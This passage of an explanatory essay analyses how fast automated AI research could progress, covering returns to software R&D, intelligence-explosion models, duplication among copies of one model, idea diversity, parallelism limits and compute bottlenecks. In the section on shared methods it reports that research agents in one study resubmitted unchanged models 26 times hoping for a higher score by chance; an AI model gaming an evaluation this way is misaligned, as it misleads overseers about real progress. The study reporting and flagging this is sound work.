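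Progress can stay fast for a while even as it slows. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in less than a year before the slowdown became severe.

Actual estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the most weight on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers log every test of a proposed change and the playing strength gained, so both effort and progress are visible in detail. The estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be 1. For four other kinds of software, the middle estimates are all above 1:

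- 1.1 for linear programming, a method for allocating resources
- 1.4 for training image-recognition systems
- 1.6 for how little data game-playing systems need to learn
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems.

These estimates are very uncertain because each relies on a single average growth rate and a count of published authors. For image recognition, the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. For comparison, the figure for the American economy is about 0.3.

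### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts with the image-recognition estimate and adjusts it five times to fit a company with fully automated research and a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, for training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Better software also makes models abler (× 2) | 2.8 |
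| Progress after initial training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

New easy ideas can appear for reasons unrelated to software research. As chips improved, researchers could train larger systems, and some algorithms work only at larger scales, so each new scale brought easy ideas that nobody had tried. Across all scales, the efficiency of image recognition doubled every nine months. At a fixed level of performance, which excludes most of this effect, it doubled only every 16 months. The hardware adjustment therefore multiplies r by 9/16 to remove the contribution of growing hardware.

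Forethought gives a final range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate at first. Its final estimate of 1.2 is close to the initial 1.4 only by coincidence, since the upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate and the downward ones cut it by more than two thirds. All the adjustments involve judgement. The factor of 2 for abler models matters most, and it lies between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 or 2.5 instead would give a final r of about 1.0 or 1.5. With no allowance for abler models, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start.

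It isn't obvious that greater ability can be converted into extra copies in this way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this would mean enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper treats ability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given set of chips. This seems to describe hard problems better, because a thousand weak attempts at one may achieve nothing. The conversion is easier to defend for small gains in ability, because a slightly better researcher can do as much as a modest number of ordinary ones.

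### New results and new combinations

In Kortum's 1994 model, growth fades without more researchers because the pool of ideas never improves. *Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching note on the model, shows how this changes if researchers learn from each success. Suppose each new record raises the floor, so that the worst idea anyone tries is half as good as the current best. With a tail index of 2.5, about 18% of new ideas then set a record, however advanced the technology already is. Each record is on average 67% better than the last, so a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth.

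In real fields, the floor probably moves but doesn't keep up perfectly. The estimates of β above already include the effect of any new problems that appeared in each field, so chips may have a low β partly because each generation of chips created new problems worth solving.

New ideas can also come from combining old ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats each idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each known ingredient. With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes, and with 40 there are about a trillion. If recipe values are exponentially distributed, the value of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, so doubling the ingredients doubles that value. Technology can then grow steadily if the number of ingredients does, even if recipe values don't have a Pareto tail.

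Kortum's account predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas, each a sizeable percentage improvement, while in Jones's account the improvements are small and their number has to keep rising. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which Jones takes as support for the combinations account. Fort and colleagues' finding that patents per research dollar are rising is also evidence for it.

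Someone still has to find out which combinations are good. Jones reports that when Paul Romer presented similar calculations, the economist George Akerlof asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones's model assumes that researchers learn the value of every combination their ingredients allow, but a laboratory could not come close to testing a trillion of them. AI agents could read about every ingredient in a field, which few people can, but this would help them much less if they had to run an expensive training experiment to judge each combination.

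### Help from other fields and other laboratories

Progress in one field can also make research easier in another, as better chips did for AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which discoveries and automation in each sector raise research productivity in others. Higher output also funds more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of ideas, even if no single field's loop is strong enough alone. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. That result depends on the assumed strength of the links between sectors, which is much harder to measure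 than progress within one field.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that laboratories that share improvements can also sustain accelerating progress together, even when none could do so alone. For example, suppose every 10% improvement at either of two rival laboratories leads to a further 8% improvement there and 3% at the other. Alone, a laboratory's improvements shrink from 10% to 8% and then to 6.4%. But if both laboratories improve by 10% and share what they learn, each gains 11% in the next round. The acceleration can still end if research difficulty rises faster than the feedback strengthens.

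Work done elsewhere partly refills the pool of ideas available to a laboratory that is adding agents. But if all its rivals expand at the same time, they also use up the ideas that the laboratories share.

### Abler models and the easy gains already taken

A better model can make more problems worth attempting even if no new ones appear. Take the earlier example of a problem worth 100 with a 1% chance of success per attempt. If the next model has a 20% chance, its first attempt is worth 20 instead of 1, and the problem moves from near the bottom of the list towards the top. A model that exceeds every human researcher might find many such problems, since nobody before it could have solved them. More copies of the old model would allow extra attempts, but would not otherwise have this effect.

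Lists of open mathematical problems are useful for studying how easy ideas run out and new ones appear, because a new model can try the same problems that an older one failed to solve. A public website collects more than a thousand problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described running a system based on Gemini on 700 problems that the site listed as open. The system settled 13. Eight already had solutions in the literature that the site had missed, and five solutions appeared to be new. The researchers concluded that the 13 had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult.

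The first capable system to go through the list solved the problems that needed only some attention, as depletion would predict, and further copies of it would have found fewer of those left. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so many of the problems it failed to solve should now be easier. If a newer model solved a large share of them, that would be evidence that new easy problems appear as models improve. The older model would need the same number of extra attempts, to check that the newer model's success didn't come just from trying again.

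But the next model starts with some of the easy ideas already used. If fully automated research would speed up software progress 30-fold, Forethought suggests, somewhat weaker systems may already have sped it up tenfold. If so, they will have taken many of the easy gains before full automation arrives, leaving software closer to its limits and r lower. Forethought also ran a version of its model in which AI improves gradually and uses up ideas along the way. Its main conclusion was still that full automation would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but was unlikely to compress more than ten.

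Weaker systems can take only the gains within their reach, so they leave more for a much more capable successor than for a slightly better one. A company can start thousands more copies of its current model in a day, and they immediately begin to use up the ideas that model can reach. Training a more capable successor may take months, and until then the extra copies depend on new problems from their own results, other fields and other laboratories.

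## Why copies of one model duplicate each other's work

A laboratory with plenty of good problems left can still waste effort, because several of its agents may choose the same one. This can happen even if the agents aren't rivals and don't share preferences. If 100 agents each independently pick one of 100 research directions at random, about 37 directions will have no agents, 37 will have one, and 26 will have two or more.

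The expected number of directions with at least one agent is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

Here N is the number of agents, and pᵢ is the chance that a given agent picks direction i. The chance that all N agents pass over that direction is (1 − pᵢ)^N, so the chance that at least one picks it is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N. The Σ adds these chances over all the directions. With 100 equally popular directions, 100 agents cover about 63 of them on average.

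The agents cover fewer directions if they share a favourite. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of picking the favourite and otherwise picks one of the other 99 directions at random. The 100 agents then cover about 40 directions. If that chance rises to 98%, they cover about three.

| Chance of picking the favourite | Directions covered by 100 agents | Directions covered by 1,000 agents | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of directions |
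|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no favourite) | 63 | 100 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 50% | 40 | 99 | 4.3 | 20 |
| 98% | 3 | 19 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The last two columns use Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how widely choices are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Entropy (H) is zero when every agent chooses the same direction, and it rises by one bit each time the number of equally popular directions doubles, so eight such directions give 3 bits. The effective number of directions, 2^H, is the number of equally popular directions that would have the same entropy. Both measures depend on how finely the work is divided, because two quite different experiments can count as the same direction if the categories are broad.

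With no favourite, the 100th agent has a 37% chance of picking a direction that nobody else has. If each agent has a 98% chance of picking the same favourite, the 100th agent's chance of finding a new direction is only 2%, but this hardly falls as more agents join. A thousand agents with this favourite cover about six times as many directions as a hundred do, while a thousand with no favourite have nearly run out of new directions. A strong favourite therefore leaves a group with little variety at any size, but doesn't necessarily make variety grow more slowly. If copies never consider a direction, pᵢ is zero and no number of copies will reach it.

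All these figures assume that the agents choose blindly. A manager with a list could send 100 agents to 100 different directions.

### Where shared favourites come from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software that runs it picks a fragment at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same weights and the same prompt assign the same probabilities, so their answers differ only because of the random picks. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely fragments are picked. Raising it makes copies differ more but also tends to produce more mistakes. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats temperature and different starting directions as two separate ways to vary what agents do.

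Random variation between copies may change little of substance. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) tested a team of copies of one model, Claude Opus. Independent AI judges compared the outputs in pairs and called all 756 comparisons ties. Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have missed small differences, but a manager who relied on such judges could not have used those differences.

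Copies also learn from the same literature, and research agents often read more of it before they start work, which makes them even more likely to choose a popular method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked teams of five agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. For each kind, the agents mostly converged on the dominant method in the literature. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

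Agents can also narrow each other's ideas through discussion. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write one joint research proposal. They repeated the discussion 50 times on each of 20 topics for each set-up and measured the effective number of different ideas among the proposals. That number divided by group size was 1.03 for groups of three and 0.47 for groups of seven, so the effective number of ideas barely rose, from about 3.1 to 3.3. Larger groups did not write more proposals, so the experiment doesn't show what the extra agents would have added by working alone. Groups started with more varied ideas when each agent wrote down its own before the discussion.

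Keeping agents apart to avoid this narrowing has a drawback, because sharing results also saves work. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum where agents posted their findings on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 23.3% with the forum. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than these 6.2 points, so the benefit is uncertain.

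### How alike the ideas are

Ideas can all be good and still be nearly the same. Earlier evaluations, such as *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), mainly judged ideas one at a time. Tang and Yang instead looked at how much the ideas within whole collections differed from one another. They chose 155 research areas in 12 fields, repeatedly gave an agent five related papers from one area, and asked for a new research idea. They tried five agent designs. All five told the model to be novel, and four let it search for more papers.

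The comparison used embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The average distance between two AI-generated ideas in the same area was 0.554, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between two human papers. The AI-generated ideas were also closer to the papers the agents had started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those starting papers. About 90% of the AI-generated ideas included a new method, but only 10.5% asked a question that the starting papers had not asked.

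In every field except mathematics, AI-generated ideas were more tightly clustered than human papers, and even in mathematics they stayed closer to their starting papers. Mixing models gave only a little more variety. Ideas from two different models in the same area were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers. Different models therefore seem to produce many similar ideas. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites another study with similar findings and suggests that the clustering may be a structural property of current models that adding agents won't change.

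The comparison probably overstates how varied human researchers' ideas are relative to the AI's. Tang and Yang compared raw AI-generated ideas with published papers, and authors usually drop a project when they find that someone else has already done it. Later papers that cite an earlier one may also come from different areas, which would increase their distance from it. An embedding measures how similar two texts are, which is an imperfect guide to whether two projects would discover the same thing. There is no way to convert a 7.5% difference in average distance into an amount of duplicated work or a value of λ, the parallel exponent.

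Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The fifth, GPT-5.4, is larger but had the least varied ideas, scoring 0.518 against 0.585 for comparable human papers.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

If copies overlap, a group of 16 may be worth much less than 16 independent agents. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, describe this with an effective channel count, K, the number of independent sources of useful evidence in a group. In their model, each channel has a chance α of supplying a missing piece of evidence, so the share still missing after K channels is at most

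(1 − α)^K

This limit has the same form as the chance that several independent attempts at a problem all fail, but with the number of channels in place of the number of agents. With α = 0.2, 16 fully independent agents would leave at most 2.8% of the evidence missing. If those 16 agents amount to only four channels, the limit is 41%.

To estimate K, Yang and colleagues turn each agent's written reasoning into an embedding and calculate the similarity between every pair. The eigenvalues of the resulting table show how the answers divide into independent patterns, and the estimate is 2 raised to the power of the eigenvalues' entropy. It is 1 when all the answers are alike and equals the number of agents when the answers have nothing in common. For example, two answers with a similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, so they count as 1.22 channels.

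The researchers tested groups of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, logic and medicine. The agents either voted on an answer or debated for four rounds first. Adding identical agents beyond about four improved results little. Two agents with different models and personas (such as an expert mathematician and a careful logician) did better than 16 identical ones, with 67.7% of answers correct against 65.3% when the groups voted. On school science questions, identical agents had an effective channel count of 1.20 and an accuracy of 81.3%, while the most varied agents had a count of 1.52 and an accuracy of 87.5%.

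Two answers to the same question share much of their content, so an estimate near 1 doesn't prove that the reasoning was identical. The estimate is better for comparing groups than for counting independent agents. The score for identical agents is also an average over three models, so a mixed group may have scored higher partly because it included whichever model was best at a given kind of question.

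The plateau at four agents probably won't carry over to research. The experiment used small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to answer test questions with known answers. A vote can produce only one answer to each question, whereas 16 research agents can each return a different useful finding. Still, the experiment shows that the number of agents in a group can be a poor measure of how much independent thinking the group does.

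### Starting agents in different places

The simplest remedy is to give each agent a different starting point. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, published by Anthropic in April 2026) tested this with teams of nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which they had to find a way to train a stronger model on labels from a small, weak model that makes many mistakes. In the main test, the weak model labeled which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

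A method scores 0 if the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the stronger model does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23.

In the directed condition, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague one-line research direction. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. Agents in the undirected condition received none. All the agents worked in separate computing environments but could post findings to a shared forum and download each other's code.

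Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, including self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and combinations of several models. At each step, they calculated entropy to measure how widely the agents' work was spread across these families. Agents without assigned directions soon gathered in a few families, such as self-training, and entropy fell sharply. Agents with assigned directions stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

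The directed team reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 agent-hours, and cost about $18,000. For the undirected team, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives only a rough figure of almost triple the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.69. So even agents that duplicated each other's work did far better than the human researchers' best attempt.

Variety may not have caused the difference. Each condition had only one team, and the agents read each other's posts, so their nine results weren't independent. The assigned directions may also have helped because they were good suggestions, not only because they differed. The best method scored 0.94 when the researchers applied it to mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement in a production model. Some of the directed team's progress was therefore specific to the original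 dataset.

Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and the pool leaned heavily towards certain directions, again including self-training. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. These trials were preliminary, but they suggest that a longer list of ideas from the same model won't necessarily be more varied.

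In the later experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no benefit from different starting points. They set up teams of five agents to protect a small model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Some teams started with no human idea, some with one human idea shared by all five agents, and some with five different human ideas. They ran each kind of team seven times.

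Teams with five different ideas began with more variety than teams that shared one idea. Their methods had 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular method families instead of 2.8. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team had about 0.4 bits of entropy, or 1.3 effective families out of eight. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

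Seven runs are better evidence than one, so this result weakens the case for assigning directions. But the agents had instructions to drop their starting idea if another clearly worked better, and they soon converged, whereas the directed agents in April stayed spread out. The experiment therefore can't show what the teams would have achieved if they had kept exploring different families.

### When most agents use the same method

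Whether concentration is harmful depends on what the agents converge on. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals used one technique, and the best method closed about 26% of the gap to a perfect score. According to Anthropic, results for the ten kinds of bad behaviour ranged from 26% to 96%, so sycophancy had the lowest. Across all ten, however, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did.

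The agents had some reason to favour the technique. When the researchers allowed only ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the best method closed 6% of the gap. When they also allowed one form of self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, the best method closed 18.7%. On two other problems, agents switched to a different family of methods after it began to perform better, so they weren't following the literature regardless of results.

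But the agents' favourites were not the only good methods. In additional runs on sycophancy and power seeking, an AI judge rejected any proposal it did not find surprising enough. The best method from these runs beat the unrestricted agents on sycophancy and matched them on power seeking. In a separate audit that tested the models in longer conversations, the surprising method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents would probably not have tried these methods without the filter, and at least one was a real improvement.

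Agents can use the same technique without repeating the same experiment. The agents working on sycophancy kept adding refinements, such as adjusting the model's internal activity so that it wrote better examples for its own training. Exact repetition seems to have been rare. Among 1,601 proposed methods across all ten problems, a monitor flagged 26 cases in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance.

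Many agents can therefore work on one family of methods without much waste, as long as each tries a different variation and the family still has room for improvement. Waste begins when another variation is worth less than a first attempt at a different family. Agents that have hardly tried other families have no good way to tell when that happens.

### When repetition is useful

Some duplicated work makes results more reliable, because repeating an experiment can show whether its result was real. Ning and colleagues had to implement the same ideas again to find that much of the winning programs' lead came from lucky implementations. The research system in *AI-Supervisor* (2026) accepts a finding only if several agents corroborate it or an experiment verifies it.

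Copies of a model can catch each other's random errors, but they are poor at catching errors that come from shared assumptions. Suppose random variation leads an agent to wrongly report a success in 10% of its experiments. If two copies run the same experiment separately, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, because the random variation in each run is independent. But if the error comes from a mistaken assumption that every copy shares, the second copy will make it too, and the figure stays at 10%. Catching such errors takes a different model or a human. In either case, a few repeats of an important result are enough, so replication can't justify a thousand copies doing the same work.

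Varied ideas, for their part, are useful only to a laboratory that can recognize the good ones. Maryanskyy and colleagues express this with a simple formula:

expected quality = s · best + (1 − s) · average

Here "best" and "average" refer to a team's answers, and s measures how well someone chooses among them, from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (always choosing the best). Suppose a varied team's answers average 60 points and its best answer typically gets 90, while copies of a strong model all score 75. The varied team does better only if s is above one half.

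In an experiment on 42 tasks, a varied team with an AI judge to pick its best answer won 81% of comparisons with a single model. A team of copies with the same kind of judge won 51%, about the rate expected by chance. When the varied team blended its answers instead of choosing one, it won only 18%. Independent judges agreed on which approach was better but found much smaller differences.

Researchers choose which ideas to pursue largely by running experiments, so the value of varied ideas depends on how good the experiments are. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped reasonable hypotheses after weak tests. A more varied team with the same habit would generate more good ideas but discard many of them.

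### Making copies less alike

Copies of a model may not always be so similar. Trammell agrees that today's copies are much less varied than human researchers and calls this a severe limitation. Even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, they would all have much the same biases. Einstein and Niels Bohr together might have developed quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins. But engineers can change a neural network far more than anyone can change a human brain. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human teams of the same size, through further training on different material and methods that let each agent keep learning from its own work.

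Experiments give this argument some support. In voting tests by Yang and colleagues, matching 16 identical agents took eight agents with different personas, four with different models but no personas, or two with both. Differences in training therefore seem to matter more than differences in instructions, which fits the idea that laboratories will have to change the weights.

Assigning roles to agents can even reduce the variety of their ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues found that groups of agents playing experts from different fields produced the equivalent of 4.7 distinct ideas, compared with 8.1 for groups playing junior researchers. The expert groups tended to agree on safe generalities, although AI judges rated their proposals slightly higher.

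Variety does not seem to come automatically with better models either. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of ideas in Tang and Yang's comparison, and Chen, Tong and colleagues found that models with stronger alignment training, which makes a model behave as its developers want, also had less varied ideas. Laboratories would probably have to train for variety, and variety may conflict with the consistency they want from a commercial product.

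Another drawback of giving agents different weights is that some versions will be worse researchers than the original, which would bring back part of the talent dilution that copying avoids. The benefits of variety may still outweigh this loss. When Maryanskyy and colleagues added a weaker model, Claude Haiku, to a varied team, the team's results improved, although they had not planned this test in advance and treat the finding as exploratory. The results probably improved because the judge could ignore the weaker model's bad answers and keep the occasional good one that the stronger models had missed. If that also holds in research, a laboratory that already runs thousands of copies of its best model could gain more from adding a somewhat weaker agent with different ideas than from adding one more copy.

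## Limits on how many problems can be worked on at once

Many problems can't be worked on until others are solved, whereas in the ranked-list model a manager can assign agents to any open problem today. Nobody could ask how to speed up the transformer before someone had invented it. Researchers can also think of ideas before they have the means to test them. One of five researchers from leading AI companies interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much weaker GPT-1 or GPT-2. A thousand extra researchers studying the technique in 2018 might have learned little about its value until someone trained a larger model.

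A field may therefore contain a million worthwhile problems and have only a few hundred that an agent could usefully start this morning.

### A hundred tasks in ten layers

Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks, each of which takes one agent a day. If the tasks are independent, 100 agents can finish the project in a day. Now suppose the tasks form ten layers of ten, and no agent can start a layer until the previous one is complete.

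| Agents | Days if tasks are independent | Days with ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

If the 100 tasks are split into ten layers of ten, an eleventh agent can only repeat another agent's task, wait for the next layer or work on a side problem outside the project. This is true even if all the tasks are equally valuable and all the agents equally able.

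More generally, a project can't finish sooner than either of two limits allows:

time ≥ the larger of W/N and D

W is the total work in agent-days, N is the number of agents, and D is the serial depth, the length in days of the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another. However large N is, the agents can finish at most W/D times as fast as one agent would, which is 10 times in this example.

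Real projects are less regular. If the layers alternate between one task and 19, the total work and the serial depth stay the same, but ten agents are too many for one layer and too few for the next, so they now need 15 days. Nineteen agents can finish in ten days, although 18 of them are idle every other day.

Extra agents help more when tasks can fail. Suppose each attempt takes a day and succeeds half the time. If each agent works only on its own task, a layer takes 4.7 days on average, because the next layer has to wait for the slowest of the ten tasks. The whole project takes about 47 days. With ten agents making independent attempts at each task, the project takes just over ten days, and adding more would save almost no time. Copies of one model would save less time if they tended to fail together.

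### A ceiling on useful agents

A constant parallel exponent λ never produces such a ceiling. If λ is one half, quadrupling the number of agents always doubles the pace of progress, however many are already at work. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find, carry out and test improvements, probably over several rounds. But if the doubling normally takes a year, a constant λ of one half implies that 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes.

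Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever researchers need to divide their work, coordinate it and put the results back together. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many agents work on the same project. Whichever is scarcer, raw effort or this technology, limits the amount of effective research:

effective research = the smaller of L and P

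L is the number of agents, and P is the maximum number that can do useful work with current tools and methods. Suppose a laboratory has 100 agents, λ is one half and P is 10,000. Expanding to 10,000 agents makes progress 10 times faster with or without this ceiling. Expanding to a million makes it 100 times faster without the ceiling, but only 10 times faster if P stays at 10,000.

An experiment with 1,000 agents could measure λ accurately in this example without revealing the ceiling. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited human research more than the ceiling has, so the history of that research may not reveal the ceiling either.

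P can rise as technology improves, and how fast it rises affects whether automated AI research keeps accelerating. Suppose that each doubling of technology makes the next one take twice as much effective research, but also lets a laboratory run three times as many agents on the same chips. Suppose also that L and P start out equal and the first doubling takes a year.

| Growth in P with each doubling of technology | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
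|---|---|---|
| 3 times or more | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | Explosion, as in standard models |
| 2.5 times | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 | Slower explosion |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |

The rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If P grows at least as fast as the number of agents, the ceiling never matters. If P grows more slowly than the number of agents but faster than technology, progress still accelerates. In this example, technology would in theory become infinitely good after five years instead of three. If P grows only as fast as technology, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. If P grew more slowly than technology, each doubling would take longer than the last.

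Forecasters often infer a technological explosion from evidence that algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown. In Trammell's model that evidence isn't enough, because P can't be inferred from it. Evidence that algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown would still rule out an explosion with fixed inputs. Trammell thinks automated research will probably cause an explosion, but considers the usual argument for one incomplete, especially on timing.

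### Sharing a fixed stock of chips

An agent with a good problem may still lack the computing power to run experiments. Denain and Wu explain in an Epoch AI article that before the final training run for a new model, companies test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that such work took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs.

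Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for experiments, and a convincing test of a new idea takes 100 chips for a week. With 100 agents, each can run one such test a week. With 10,000 agents, the laboratory can still run only 100 a week. The other 9,900 agents can help design those tests or look for ideas that take only a fraction of the chips to test. If the agents run on the same chips and use half a chip each, 10,000 of them take up 5,000 chips, which leaves enough for only 50 of the 100-chip tests a week.

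Moving to problems that need less compute can be sensible. If a 100-chip test yields 10 units of progress and a one-chip test yields 1, a laboratory with 100 chips makes ten times as much progress by running small tests. But the agents will eventually run out of good small tests, and some of the best ideas don't work at small scale. The researcher who mentioned human feedback also gave the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that researchers relying on small tests would have badly underestimated the transformer.

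There is little direct evidence on how much a shortage of chips would slow researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, report an informal Slack poll of AI safety researchers on how fast they would progress with a tenth of their current compute. The median answer was 0.6 times their current speed, and the answers ranged from 0.2 to 1. If agents slowed by the same amount, ten times as many agents sharing the same chips would do six times as much work, before any loss from duplication or poorer problems. The range of answers implies between two and ten times as much work.

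Only six people answered the poll, and they were guessing. Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought the respondents' work needed less compute than frontier AI research, so they lowered the figure to 0.4 for frontier researchers. Ten times as many agents would then do four times as much work. The lower figure is also a guess, and neither comes from an experiment in which researchers lost access to chips.

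The five researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 considered a more extreme scenario, in which their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while compute for experiments grew at its usual rate. They expected this 900-fold increase in labour to make AI progress only about 2 to 20 times faster. Most saw the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Forethought's interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks.

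Economists disagree about how far plentiful labour can make up for scarce experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models this question in two ways and gets opposite answers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, takes seriously the objection that limited compute would prevent such an explosion, but finds it unconvincing.

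### Tasks that AI does not speed up

Extra AI labour might also fail to speed up parts of research other than experiments. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) gives a general way to calculate how much the tasks that AI doesn't speed up matter. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones who developed the idea production function.) His model treats research as a large set of tasks and the rate of progress as an average of their outputs.

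The type of average matters a great deal. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one to a million. The ordinary average rises to about 500,000. The harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/output, rises only to about 2, because the slow task still holds back the whole project. The parameter θ sets the type of average, with θ = 1 giving the ordinary average and θ = −1 giving the harmonic mean. In earlier work on hundreds of scientific and technological fields, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated that θ is about −1 for the median field. Their estimate comes from differences between members of human teams, so the value for AI agents could be different.

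In one of Benjamin Jones's examples, a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on human researchers. If AI became infinitely productive at every task machines already do, progress would be 2.25 times faster. An unlimited supply of free AI workers for those tasks would have the same effect.

The 2.25 figure combines two gains. The tasks that still take effort accounted for two thirds of what held progress back, so removing the other third makes progress 1.5 times faster. The laboratory can also spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks, which is 1.5 times as much as before, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. But if those tasks need something the laboratory can't quickly buy, such as more chips for experiments, it loses the second gain. The table shows both ceilings for θ = −1, and the ceiling for fixed inputs is calculated from the same average.

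| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if the budget can move | Ceiling if other inputs are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 15 times |

All of these ceilings assume infinitely productive AI, so a real laboratory would stay below them. Because of these ceilings, automating a wider range of tasks can be far more valuable than adding agents to the tasks already automated. Benjamin Jones applies this point to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's idea of millions of AI geniuses in a data centre. If they could do less than half of human research tasks, even unlimited numbers of them would not make progress ten times faster.

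Past improvements in research tools give this view some support. Benjamin Jones notes that a computer takes a minute to do a large matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economic knowledge has not advanced nearly that fast. He expects the ceiling to be very high in pure mathematics or software design, where almost all the work is thinking, and much lower in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are much of the work. AI research is also software work, but it relies heavily on experiments, so its ceiling could be closer to that of the experimental sciences.

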